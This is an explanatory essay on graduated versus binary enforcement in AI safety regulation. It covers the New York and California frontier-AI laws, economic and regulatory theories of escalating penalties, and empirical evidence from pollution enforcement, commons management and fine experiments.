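# Graduated and Binary Enforcement in AI Safety Rules

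## What is the difference between graduated and binary enforcement?

Under graduated enforcement, the response to a breach or a danger grows in steps with the seriousness, repetition or persistence of the problem. An authority might begin with a question or a warning, go on to fines and restrictions, and withdraw permission altogether only if those fail. Binary enforcement does nothing until the problem crosses a single cutoff, and then applies the full response. Legislators and companies now face this choice in artificial intelligence when they write safety laws, set limits on the sale of advanced chips, or decide who may use a powerful model.

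British driving law uses both binary and graduated enforcement. People can usually start driving a car at 17, according to the government's guidance in *Driving lessons and learning to drive*, and being careful or nearly 17 doesn't exempt a sixteen-year-old. Penalty points are graduated, with each offence carrying between 1 and 11. *Penalty points (endorsements)* lists 3 points for driving with defective brakes, 3 to 6 for speeding on a public road and 3 to 11 for causing death by dangerous driving. A court can ban a driver who collects 12 points within three years. The ban lasts six months the first time, twelve months for a second disqualification within three years and two years for a third, according to *Driving disqualifications*.

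New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act combines a binary threshold with graduated penalties. It concerns frontier AI, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. That definition is hard to write into a statute, so legislators use the amount of computation that went into training a model. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs) in total. The act imposes duties only on frontier developers, meaning companies that train models above that threshold, so a developer just below it has none. Large frontier developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York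 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Trigger, duty and sanction

New York's law can be both binary and graduated because a regime has three parts, each of which can be all-or-nothing or stepped. The trigger determines whether a rule applies, the duty is what the rule requires, and the sanction is what happens to someone who breaches that duty.

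California's law shows how much the parts can differ. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same 10^26 threshold as New York and counts later rounds of training towards it as well as the original run. Frontier developers count as large if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,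 or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. They must summarise their risk assessments for the public and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from their own internal use of their models.

So the duties are tiered, but the penalty barely is. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a violation brings a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Scaling the penalty to severity is a graduated feature, but the clause has no warning stage or suspension, and the cap is the same for a tenth violation as for the first. The clause also covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must report incidents to the state, but the clause provides no penalty if it doesn't.

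This pattern is easy to miss because "tiered" sounds like it describes the whole regime, when it usually describes only the duties. Legislators sort companies into tiers, before anyone has broken a rule, so that a start-up does not face the same paperwork as a very large company. Whether penalties should increase is a separate question, about how companies behave after an enforcer catches them. A drafter can grade the duties carefully and still write only one sentence on penalties.

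Conversely, a single trigger can lead to a long enforcement ladder, the ordered set of responses from mildest to most severe. A speed limit is one number, but breaking it can lead to 3 to 6 points, a ban at 12 points, and longer bans for repeat offenders. Britain responds much more bluntly to the same offences and points when drivers passed their test within the last two years. They lose their licence at 6 points and, according to *Penalty points (endorsements)*, must then pass both the theory and practical tests again.

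Graduated penalties can also be light. In addition to its rising penalties, the New York State Senate provided for a penalty of $1,000 for each day a large developer fails to file a required disclosure statement, or $365,000 for a full year. The $3 million cap for a repeated violation is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers. New York has more penalty levels than California, but the difference between the highest and lowest probably matters little to a company with billions in revenue.

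Each step in a graduated system is itself a cutoff. A driver with 11 penalty points cannot be banned under the twelve-point rule, but one more point allows a court to impose the ban. A cutoff where a small change in behaviour causes a jump in burdens or duties is called a notch. It gives people a reason to stop just short of it.

Whether a requirement is specific or broad is a separate question from whether its enforcement is graduated or binary. Schuett and colleagues, writing about how to regulate frontier AI, compare specific rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing models, with broad principles, such as a demand that systems be safe and secure. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they become outdated quickly, while principles adapt better. Schuett and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum and expect the right point to vary from one requirement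 to the next. Either kind of requirement can carry a single large fine or a series of escalating penalties. Vague principles probably favour graduated enforcement, though, because it is hard to justify starting with the full penalty against a company that could not have known what "safe" required.

### Punishing breaches and scaling precautions

A regime can respond to wrongdoing or to a danger that has grown without anyone breaking a rule. People often confuse the two.

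The British rules in *Epilepsy and driving* separate graduated restrictions from punishment. The licensing agency, the DVLA, takes away the licence of a driver who has had seizures while awake and lost consciousness, and the driver can reapply after at least a year without another. After a first-ever seizure, six months can be enough if the agency's medical advisers see no high risk of a repeat. For a bus, coach or lorry licence, somebody who has had more than one seizure must go ten years without a seizure or epilepsy medication and show a risk of recurrence below 2%. These restrictions are severe and come in steps, but the drivers have done nothing wrong. The punishment in the guidance is a fine of up to £1,000 for drivers who do not tell the DVLA about a condition that affects their driving.

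A fine is based on what the driver did, while a precaution is based on what is likely to happen next, so it makes sense to lift the precaution when the danger passes, whatever the driver's past conduct. Penalties can't deter a seizure, but they can affect whether the driver reports it. A driver who expects to lose a licence has a strong reason not to report a seizure, which is presumably why the fine exists.

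Much of AI safety policy consists of precautions. A developer can keep all its promises and still find in testing that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards, and a developer's scaling policy is its published rules linking such abilities to safeguards. Danger can also rise after release, when someone discovers a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by acting on a computer. Developers often run them in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits what the agent can read, change or reach. Tightening the sandbox after a risky action is also a precaution rather than a punishment, since an agent cannot be fined.

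Governments also take precautions, such as export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or know-how abroad or making them available to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export control to block non-US citizens from accessing two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos and Fable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, presents the order as part of the government's reaction to what such models could do, after reports that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

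California's statute combines graduated and binary enforcement. A large developer must publish a framework describing its capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them, but it chooses both itself. It may train a model that crosses one of those thresholds, but failing to apply the safeguards it promised is an offence that exposes it to the $1 million penalty. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also leaves a developer with a vague framework fewer promises to break.

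### Why rules use thresholds at all

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, defines a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Thresholds spare small organisations burdens they could not carry. They also help regulators focus their attention. For example, US law requires closer supervision of banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

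The cost is a mismatch with the thing that matters. Most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides the world in two, and it has to use something measurable even where the risk itself is not. Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidates for AI into four kinds, according to what they measure:

- the developer, for example its number of employees;
- the cost of making the model, including training compute;
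- the model itself, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- the model's impact, for example its number of commercial users.

No single measure is best in every respect. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so it knows early which duties will apply. It can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists, and its impact only after release, which is too late to trigger duties about how to train it. Outsiders also need to be able to check the measurement. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI rule that let each company decide whether it was covered, so very few took any steps to comply.

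Compute does well on timing, fairly well on measurement, and poorly as a guide to danger. It does not reflect how widely people use a model, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. The report concludes that compute should not be used alone and works best as an easy first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. It rates ordinary measures of company size even lower, because small firms can build influential models, and gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It also recommends that legislators make it possible to replace the metric as well as update the threshold.

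Three months later California enacted a compute threshold combined with a revenue threshold, which follows the advice not to use compute alone but adds a kind of measure the report distrusted. In its findings, the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The thresholds also cover very few models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 operations and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. Even so, the approach has spread. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, another Washington think tank, lists California, New York and Illinois among the states that had enacted frontier AI laws by October.

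### Four questions for any regime

The trigger for enforcement may be a quantity such as compute, a measured ability, an accident or a broken duty. It shows whether the regime punishes or takes precautions, and how early the regime can act.

The decision-maker varies from rule to rule. A British court decides how long a driving ban lasts, but the DVLA's medical advisers judge a driver's risk of another seizure. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. In the European Union, the AI Office can place a model in the strictest tier even if it falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Under a scaling policy, the developer normally judges its own model.

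The number of steps in a graduated system matters less than how much the severity rises between them and how severe the last one is. It also matters whether an enforcer has to start with the mildest step. British courts, for example, can ban a driver for a single serious offence, regardless of how many points are on the licence.

Some rules let a person or company return to a lower level of enforcement, and others don't. Penalty points count towards a twelve-point driving ban for three years, and a driver whose seizures stop can reapply for a licence. A Californian developer leaves the heavier tier if its revenue falls below $500 million, but it can't move back below the compute threshold, because the definition covers anyone who has ever trained a model above it. New York's penalty clause sets no period after which an old violation stops counting, so a company that breaks the law once and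 then complies for ten years would still face the $3 million cap for its next violation.

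## Why might escalating penalties work better than one large penalty?

The economic theory of punishment initially supports one large penalty. The economist Gary Becker set out the theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from other uses of their time and money. In the simplest version, a firm multiplies the penalty by the chance of receiving it. A one-in-five chance of a $500,000 fine is an expected penalty of $100,000, so the firm breaks the rule if doing so is worth more than that.

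Catching offenders is expensive because it takes inspectors, lawyers and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If only the expected penalty matters, a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing each one more harshly. A 1% chance of a $10 million fine has the same expected penalty as a 20% chance of a $500,000 fine, but requires a twentieth as many convictions. At the extreme, the government would set a single enormous penalty and impose it on almost nobody.

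Becker did not think the argument always held. People who dislike risk respond more to the size of a punishment than to the chance of it, but people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance, and for them the best policy keeps both the chance and the size moderate. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict.

### Giving firms a reason to stop at a small breach

Offenders choose how much harm to do as well as whether to do any. Stigler (1974) pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that if a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, "he had just as well take $5,000". Marginal deterrence is the extra discouragement from committing a larger offence instead of a smaller one. A flat penalty provides it only if the larger offence is more likely to be punished.

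Suppose a firm can gain 30 from a small breach or 45 from a large one, and the chance of punishment is one half in both cases.

| Breach | Gain | Net gain with a flat fine of 40 | Net gain with fines of 40 and 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Large | 45 | 25 | 5 |

Under the flat fine, the expected penalty is 20 for either breach, so the firm picks the large one. With fines of 40 for the small breach and 80 for the large one, the expected penalty for the large breach rises to 40, and the firm picks the small one. For this to work, the expected penalty has to increase by more than the gain between the small breach and the large one. Here the expected penalty increases by 20 and the gain by 15.

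The firm still breaks the rule in both cases. A flat fine above 90 would stop it, so marginal deterrence matters most when fines cannot go that high or when some firms have much more to gain than others. A large flat fine deters more firms, but it gives the remaining offenders no reason to choose the smaller breach. If the flat fine is 100, a firm that gains 60 from the small breach and 75 from the large one, after paying the fine, will choose the large one.

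An enforcer can also create marginal deterrence by looking harder for serious breaches, as Stigler expected governments to do. In the example, if the chance of punishment for the large breach rises to 90%, a flat fine of 40 is enough to make the small breach more attractive, because the firm expects to keep only 9 from the large one.

Stigler gave a separate reason for punishing first offenders lightly: a first offence may be close to an accident and unlikely to happen again, which would make a heavy penalty wasteful. He compared the problem to statistical inference, since an authority judges how inclined someone is to offend from a sample of their behaviour, and a longer record gives a better estimate. New York's higher maximum for repeat violations fits this argument, while California's instruction to scale the penalty to severity fits the argument about marginal deterrence.

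Neither argument requires penalties to rise smoothly. Rasmusen (1995) modelled the harm from crime, the cost of careful trials, and the harm of convicting innocent people. In that model, the best penalty sometimes jumps as the harm from the crime increases.

### Severe penalties that nobody expects

Becker's calculation assumes that a government can set the size of a penalty and the chance of receiving it separately. In practice, enforcers are often reluctant to use their harshest powers. A fine of 10 imposed 80% of the time has an expected cost of 8. A ban that would cost the firm 1,000 but is imposed only 0.5% of the time has an expected cost of 5. The ban is a hundred times as severe, yet it deters less if the firm weighs only the expected cost. A firm that fears ruin might still worry more about the ban.

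In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made credibility central to their case for escalating penalties. They describe agencies whose only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is too drastic to be politically possible except after an extraordinary offence, so the agency's threats carry little weight. They saw the same problem in criminal justice, where many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers if the law makes prison mandatory. A very strict law can therefore leave most breaches unpunished. Intermediate penalties help because an enforcer can choose one that the public will accept for the breach.

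Even a credible threat costs the regulator money. Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that a regulator rarely has to carry out its threats against firms that rarely offend. To keep the same threat credible to frequent offenders, it has to penalise them repeatedly. The upper steps of an enforcement ladder are mostly for those firms, so they are the most expensive to maintain.

This trade-off also applies to AI law. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for legislators and lawyers, includes the certainty and severity of penalties among seven factors to consider when designing an intervention.

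### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew graduated enforcement as a pyramid, wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. In their main example, the regulator first tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then brings a criminal prosecution. A firm that still refuses faces a temporary shutdown or a suspended licence, and finally loses the licence for good. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures. Ayres and Braithwaite offer these steps only as an illustration and expect them to differ between industries.

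The pattern of moves comes from tit-for-tat, a strategy in game theory. John Scholz modelled regulation as a repeated game in which the firm and the regulator both do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. A regulator playing tit-for-tat cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again. This makes cooperation the profitable choice even for a firm that cares only about money.

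Braithwaite reached the same strategy through interviews and observation in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. Many managers wanted to make money but also to obey the law or look after their residents, and treating them as crooks could destroy that goodwill. The book gives the example of a taxpayer who has made an honest mistake. He fights if the auditor threatens him, but is more likely to apologise and pay if the auditor assumes good faith.

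Persuasion also takes fewer resources than punishment, since a punitive mining inspectorate spends more time in court than in mines. It also helps inspectors learn about hazards. Braithwaite saw safety managers take inspectors aside and show them problems that head office had refused to pay to fix, while confrontational inspectors learned much less.

Persuasion needs a credible threat behind it, however. Ayres and Braithwaite quote Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. He estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These figures are one administrator's impression, but they help explain why the pyramid has a severe sanction at the top. Ignoring a warning letter is risky only if something worse will follow. Revoking a licence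 also stops firms that are too stubborn or irrational to respond to fines.

The book predicts that a more severe final sanction will lead to more cases being resolved through cooperation. A study of 96 Australian regulators found that some had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or shutting down broadcasters, but hardly ever used them. This fits the prediction, but the data could not show whether those regulators achieved their goals. An agency too close to its industry would also leave its powers unused.

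Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a second pyramid for whole industries. The lowest level is self-regulation, and the second is "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the government approves and enforces them. The next two levels are government rules with discretionary punishment and government rules with automatic punishment. California's frontier AI law is close to the second level, although the state enforces developers' safety frameworks without first approving them.

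### Objections to the pyramid

Langbein and Kerwin argued in 1985 that firms negotiating over compliance often gain by holding out, since delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite agreed that this was a problem for simple tit-for-tat but argued that the pyramid solves it, because a firm that holds out faces rising penalties and more frequent inspections. The pyramid deters delay only if the penalties rise fast enough. If delay saves a firm 5 a month and the first fine arrives after six months of letters, the fine must exceed 30 to make the delay unprofitable.

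A regulator may also be bluffing. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors, who presented prosecution as inevitable and terrible when the fines were tiny. The bluff helped them secure compliance, but a company willing to go to court could expose it. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that it would last long in a country as litigious as the United States.

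Other critics think the pyramid covers too little of a regulator's job. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what the pyramid and rival theories offer to regulators who struggle to detect breaches, assess their own performance or move staff to where they are needed. The question is fair, since an agency that cannot find breaches has little use for a plan for responding to them. Kolieb, in *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward*, keeps the basic idea but proposes a "regulatory diamond" that adds rewards and is meant to correct several of the pyramid's drawbacks.

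Critics also complain that the pyramid gives the state too large a role when power is spread across many organisations. Braithwaite's *Regulatory Capitalism* (2008) devotes a chapter to this "nodal governance" critique. His website's page on responsive regulation includes a "pyramid of networked escalation", in which a regulator that cannot succeed alone brings in other organisations as it moves up the pyramid. The page also lists later studies that he considers evidence for the approach.

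### Closer inspection for past offenders

Many firms comply with environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small, which Becker's calculation does not explain. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a model in which a firm's record affects how closely the regulator watches it. The regulator inspects one group of firms rarely and fines violators lightly. It inspects a second group more often and fines violators heavily. A firm in the first group moves to the second if an inspector catches it breaking the rules, and gets a chance to return when an inspector finds it complying.

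Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, assigned values to the model for a laboratory experiment. Firms in the lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. In one version, compliance cost 200 per period, a firm that passed an inspection in the strict group had a 90% chance of moving to the lenient group, and the game had a 90% chance of continuing for another period.

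In the strict group, the expected fine is 150 per period and compliance costs 200, so a firm considering only a single period should break the rule. But a firm that never complies stays in the strict group and can expect to pay 1,500 in total. If it complies until it is moved to the lenient group and then goes back to breaking the rule, its expected total cost is about 877. The prospect of lighter treatment makes it worth paying more for compliance than the expected fine, an effect economists call leverage.

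Escalating penalties need to give firms a realistic chance of leaving the strict group. If the chance of release after a passed inspection falls from 90% to 10%, the expected cost of complying in that group rises to about 1,737, and the firm prefers to keep paying fines. This is a reason to let old violations expire, which New York's penalty clause does not do.

Harrington's scheme does not produce full compliance. Firms with low compliance costs always comply, firms with very high costs never do, and those in between cheat whenever they are in the lenient group. Cason and Gangadharan mention a variant with a third group for habitual offenders that no firm can leave. This variant can reduce violations dramatically, but if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the third group.

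The original result also assumes that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result does not necessarily hold without those assumptions. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation for the same puzzle, in which an agency tolerates some breaches in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

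A regulator can also apply escalation across a company's operations. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) studies environmental enforcement in Texas, where a violation at one plant can bring more scrutiny to the owner's other plants. This helps a regulator find bad actors without inspecting everyone, if plants with the same owner have similar compliance costs. An AI regulator could similarly examine all of a developer's models more closely after a breach involving one of them.

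### Why neighbours start with small fines

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists graduated sanctions among the design principles these communities shared. They punished a first offence lightly, but the sanctions could rise as far as banishment.

Her explanation is that most people will follow a rule as long as they believe others are following it. An offender who is caught learns that the monitoring works and that neighbours who cheat will probably get caught too. A small fine and some damage to the offender's reputation may then be enough. A large fine for someone who broke the rule in an emergency could cause resentment and make future cooperation less likely. The person imposing the penalty might be in the same trouble next year and want some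 understanding. Repeat offenders are more dangerous because they can convince everyone else that only fools obey, so their penalties increase.

These communities had advantages that most regulators lack. Their members farmed the same land year after year, expected their grandchildren to inherit it, and knew a lot about each other's circumstances. Monitoring was often a by-product of ordinary work, as when one farmer waited beside a canal for another's turn to end. Ostrom also chose her cases because they had lasted, and she called her list of principles speculative. The cases show that a durable system can include graduated sanctions, but they don't show that the sanctions are why it lasted.

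Simulations give the idea mixed support. In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions*, Zosh modelled people sharing a resource and let the rules evolve. Graduated sanctions appeared when a central planner set fines and could not redistribute the money, but only if the simulated people used similarity in their decisions. Harsh penalties appeared instead when the planner could redistribute the money. Groups that elected representatives managed the resource fairly well without graduated sanctions.

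Ostrom herself described a case where leniency would have been reckless. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, one farmer breaking a dike to take water could have done enormous damage to the others, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes every night until the emergency was over.

### Where frontier AI may not fit the theory

These arguments depend on the enforcer and the firm continuing to deal with each other. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails against a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once. Frontier developers usually expect to release more models and file more reports, so this condition mostly holds. It would be less secure if a developer believed that one model could put it permanently ahead of its rivals, or that it would go bankrupt without a quick release. In Harrington's model, with the numbers above, complying in the strict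 group stops being worthwhile if the chance of another period falls from 90% to 40%. The expected cost is then about 267 for complying and 250 for never complying.

Escalation also depends on noticing small breaches. A nursing home inspector can see whether staff have tied residents to their chairs, but a skipped safety test or an unreported internal use of a model is much harder for an outsider to see. If the first visible breach is a disaster, the enforcer has had no chance to use the lower steps. Reporting duties and whistleblower protection help enforcers learn of small breaches, as does the kind of cooperative relationship that led mine managers to confide in inspectors.

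Escalation also takes time. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to give plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each step. In their Australian nursing home example, the follow-up visits take a month or two and the next full inspection comes a year or two later. Curl and Rozenshtein describe AI progress as rapid and uneven, with coding tools going from autocompleting code to writing software with little human oversight. A developer could replace a model while the regulator was still discussing it.

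If a company misses a reporting deadline, it can still file after a warning, and little is lost. But no penalty can undo the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or the deaths that California's law on catastrophic risk is meant to prevent. For breaches like these, the first response has to come before the harm, which is part of the case for absolute limits.

Finally, the enforcer has to be able to punish any particular firm. That is easier with thousands of nursing homes than with AI developers, because very few models exceed the compute threshold in the California and New York laws. Suspending one of these models could disrupt a large share of the market, including businesses and public bodies that had done nothing wrong. A developer that knows this may doubt that the regulator would ever use its harshest penalty, and may then take the warnings less seriously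 too. But a regulator with so few companies to watch can get to know each of them well, and Ostrom's villagers relied on that kind of knowledge when deciding how lenient to be.

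## Do escalating sanctions improve compliance?

Escalating sanctions probably improve compliance in some settings, but few studies can show that escalation itself was the cause. The strongest field evidence comes from American air pollution rules and suggests a large benefit. Results from other regulators are mixed, and the AI evidence comes from simulations in which language models play the companies.

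### Isolating the effect of escalation

When a regulator introduces an enforcement ladder, it usually changes several things at once. Suppose an agency inspects each factory once every ten years and fines it $20,000 for a violation, then starts inspecting known violators every year and fining them $60,000. If violations fall, firms may be reacting to the extra inspections, which make a violation harder to hide, or to the higher average fine. They may also be reacting to escalation itself, because the next violation will cost them more than the last. The agency could have produced the first two effects without a ladder, by inspecting every firm more often and raising fines for all of them.

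A clean test would keep inspections and average penalties the same and change only how the penalty varies with a firm's record. For example, one group of firms could pay $20,000 for every violation, while another pays $10,000 for the first and $30,000 for the second. A firm with two violations pays $40,000 in either group. If the second group commits fewer repeat violations, escalation is the likely reason. That group might also commit more first violations because the first penalty is lower, so the researcher would need to count both first and repeat violations.

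Agencies seldom run such tests, and they don't punish at random. The firms with the heaviest penalties are usually the worst offenders, so simply comparing their compliance with that of other firms can make penalties look useless or even harmful.

### Air pollution in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency labels some plants "high priority violators", then inspects them more often and fines them more heavily until they fix the problem. A Texas oil refinery received the label in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. When it had another minor release in 2012, the regulator fined it twice as much as it had for similar releases before the leak. The refinery lost the label in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control.

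In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimate that if this system had no escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines, and that keeping damage at its current level would take 519% more in fines.

Nobody has observed the EPA without escalation, so these figures come from a model. The researchers used seven years of records from high-polluting industries, comprising more than 2.3 million observations, each covering one plant for one quarter. From the plants' decisions about when to invest in pollution control, they inferred how burdensome plants found investment, fines, inspections and the high-priority label. They then simulated how the same plants would respond to other penalties. The working paper (2018, revised 2019), whose estimates differ slightly from the published ones, gives the averages per plant per quarter.

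| Policy | Pollution damage | Fines | Share of plants with the high-priority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current escalation | $1.51 million | $300 | 1.3% |
| No escalation, same total fines | $3.97 million | $300 | 30.1% |
| No escalation, same pollution damage | $1.51 million | $1,900 | 2.7% |
| Double fines for high-priority violators | $1.47 million | $350 | 1.0% |
| Fines equal to the damage caused | $1.31 million | $54,760 | 1.7% |

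Escalation saves so much in fines because the regulator can threaten far more than it collects. Blundell and colleagues give the example of a plant that has one violation and can repair it before the next inspection. If the regulator charges a fixed fine for every outstanding violation, the plant pays before it has had a chance to make the repair. Under an escalating scheme, the regulator can fine only plants that did not attempt a repair. If the threatened fine is large enough, every plant facing it invests in repairs and so avoids the fine.

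This study comes close to isolating the effect of escalating fines. Its simulation holds total fines constant and keeps the EPA's inspection rules, so inspectors still visit high-priority violators more often. But the simulation also removes every other drawback of the high-priority label. In a simpler version of the model, plants treated the label as equivalent to a fine of $10,900 per quarter, perhaps because it damages their reputation. Some of the estimated benefit may therefore come from the label.

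The size of the benefit also depends heavily on how much plants differ. When the model assumes that every plant has the same costs, removing escalation raises damage only from $1.54 million to $1.87 million, with a standard error of $0.26 million, which is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The large estimate appears when compliance costs some plants much more than others and the regulator cannot tell which. Escalation then works partly by sorting plants, because it reserves heavy fines for those that did not respond to light ones.

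Escalating the EPA's fines more steeply adds little. Doubling them for high-priority violators reduces pollution damage by less than 3%. Pollution is lowest when a plant's fine equals the damage it causes. That policy cuts damage by 13% but requires average fines about 180 times as high as the EPA's, which fits Becker's argument for large penalties. Escalation looks best when a regulator finds fines difficult to impose, though it allows more minor violations.

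Another weakness is the model's assumption that plants correctly judge how regulators will treat them. The researchers also lacked detailed pollution data for most observations. The benefit of escalation varies by industry. Without it, fines would have to rise by 288% for utilities and 1,119% for mining and extraction to hold pollution constant. These figures differ nearly fourfold within air pollution alone, so the headline figure is not a sound estimate for AI.

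The general finding applies best to duties that a developer must meet repeatedly, such as filing risk summaries or reporting incidents. It applies poorly to rare disasters, because one failure by one AI developer could account for most of the harm. Pollution damage, by contrast, adds up across thousands of plants, so a policy can do well on average even if some plants ignore it. A regulator with only five developers to watch also has less need for sanctions that sort them by compliance cost. It can ask each developer what compliance would cost, although developers have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

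### Shared forests, fisheries and irrigation

Since Ostrom proposed graduated sanctions as a feature of lasting communities, researchers have looked for them in many more places. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) drew 77 cases from 91 studies. For each case, it recorded which of Ostrom's principles were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term.

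Only 36 cases had enough information about graduated sanctions. Of the 20 communities that used them, 13 succeeded (65%), compared with 4 of the 16 communities that didn't use them (25%). A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.019), and the correlation is moderate (about 0.4).

Monitoring was much more strongly associated with success than graduated sanctions were. Where the monitors used the resource or answered to its users, 27 of 28 communities succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 elsewhere. The two results cover different sets of cases, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that good monitoring should take priority over graduated sanctions.

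The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of escalation, because a community without graduated sanctions might have had fixed penalties or no working penalties at all. Cox and colleagues describe research on three communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated penalties on paper. Only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well, so the contrast there was between enforcing the rules and not enforcing them.

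Cause and effect can also run in either direction. Researchers who studied 95 community-managed forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hire guards and impose more fines when their forest is already in trouble. This could hide a benefit from sanctions. A false benefit could also appear, since a community that is good at cooperating may find it easier both to agree on fair penalties and to look after its forest. Some critics go further and argue that close communities do not need sanctions. In the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus about water.

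Frontier developers are few, like the members of these communities, but they cannot watch one another as easily. Overfishing hurts the people who fish, so they have a direct interest in enforcing the limits, but most victims of an AI disaster would probably be people outside the AI companies. The case studies therefore provide very little evidence about whether a government should escalate its fines for AI companies.

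A laboratory experiment can separate cause from effect. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024), participants shared a resource and could punish each other for taking too much. The researchers compared graduated sanctions, which depended on a player's past behaviour, with strict ones. Graduated sanctions worked better in the long term. The results also partly supported the researchers' expectation that sanctions would work better when players chose the type themselves.

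This is the most direct comparison between the two kinds of sanction, though graduated and strict penalties can differ in average size as well as pattern. The long-term advantage fits the theory that escalation works through repeated dealings, which frontier developers can usually expect too. But the players were punishing their equals for small stakes, while frontier developers have legal departments and can have billions of dollars at stake.

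### Small fines that backfire

The first sanction in an escalating series is usually mild, and a mild penalty can do more harm than none. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied late pickups at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, then worth about $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late pickups at the six centres gradually rose to roughly double their earlier level, and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine.

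One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Another is that parents hadn't known how the centres would react to persistent lateness, and might have feared that a centre would refuse to keep their child. When the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst consequence was a charge of about $3.

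These explanations imply different designs for an enforcement ladder. If the problem is that a fine looks like a price, the first step should be a warning, which tells the firm it has done something wrong without putting a price on the violation. If the problem is that a small fine reveals a weak enforcer, the regulator should make the higher steps public from the start. Parents would have understood a $3 fine differently if they had known that their child would lose the place after the fifth late arrival in a month.

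The day-care experiment shows that a small first fine can be worse than none if people think it will never rise. It doesn't show that escalating sanctions fail, because the fine stayed the same throughout. Parents also kept arriving late after the fine was removed, so a regulator that starts with a trivial fine may not be able to restore the old norm by abolishing it.

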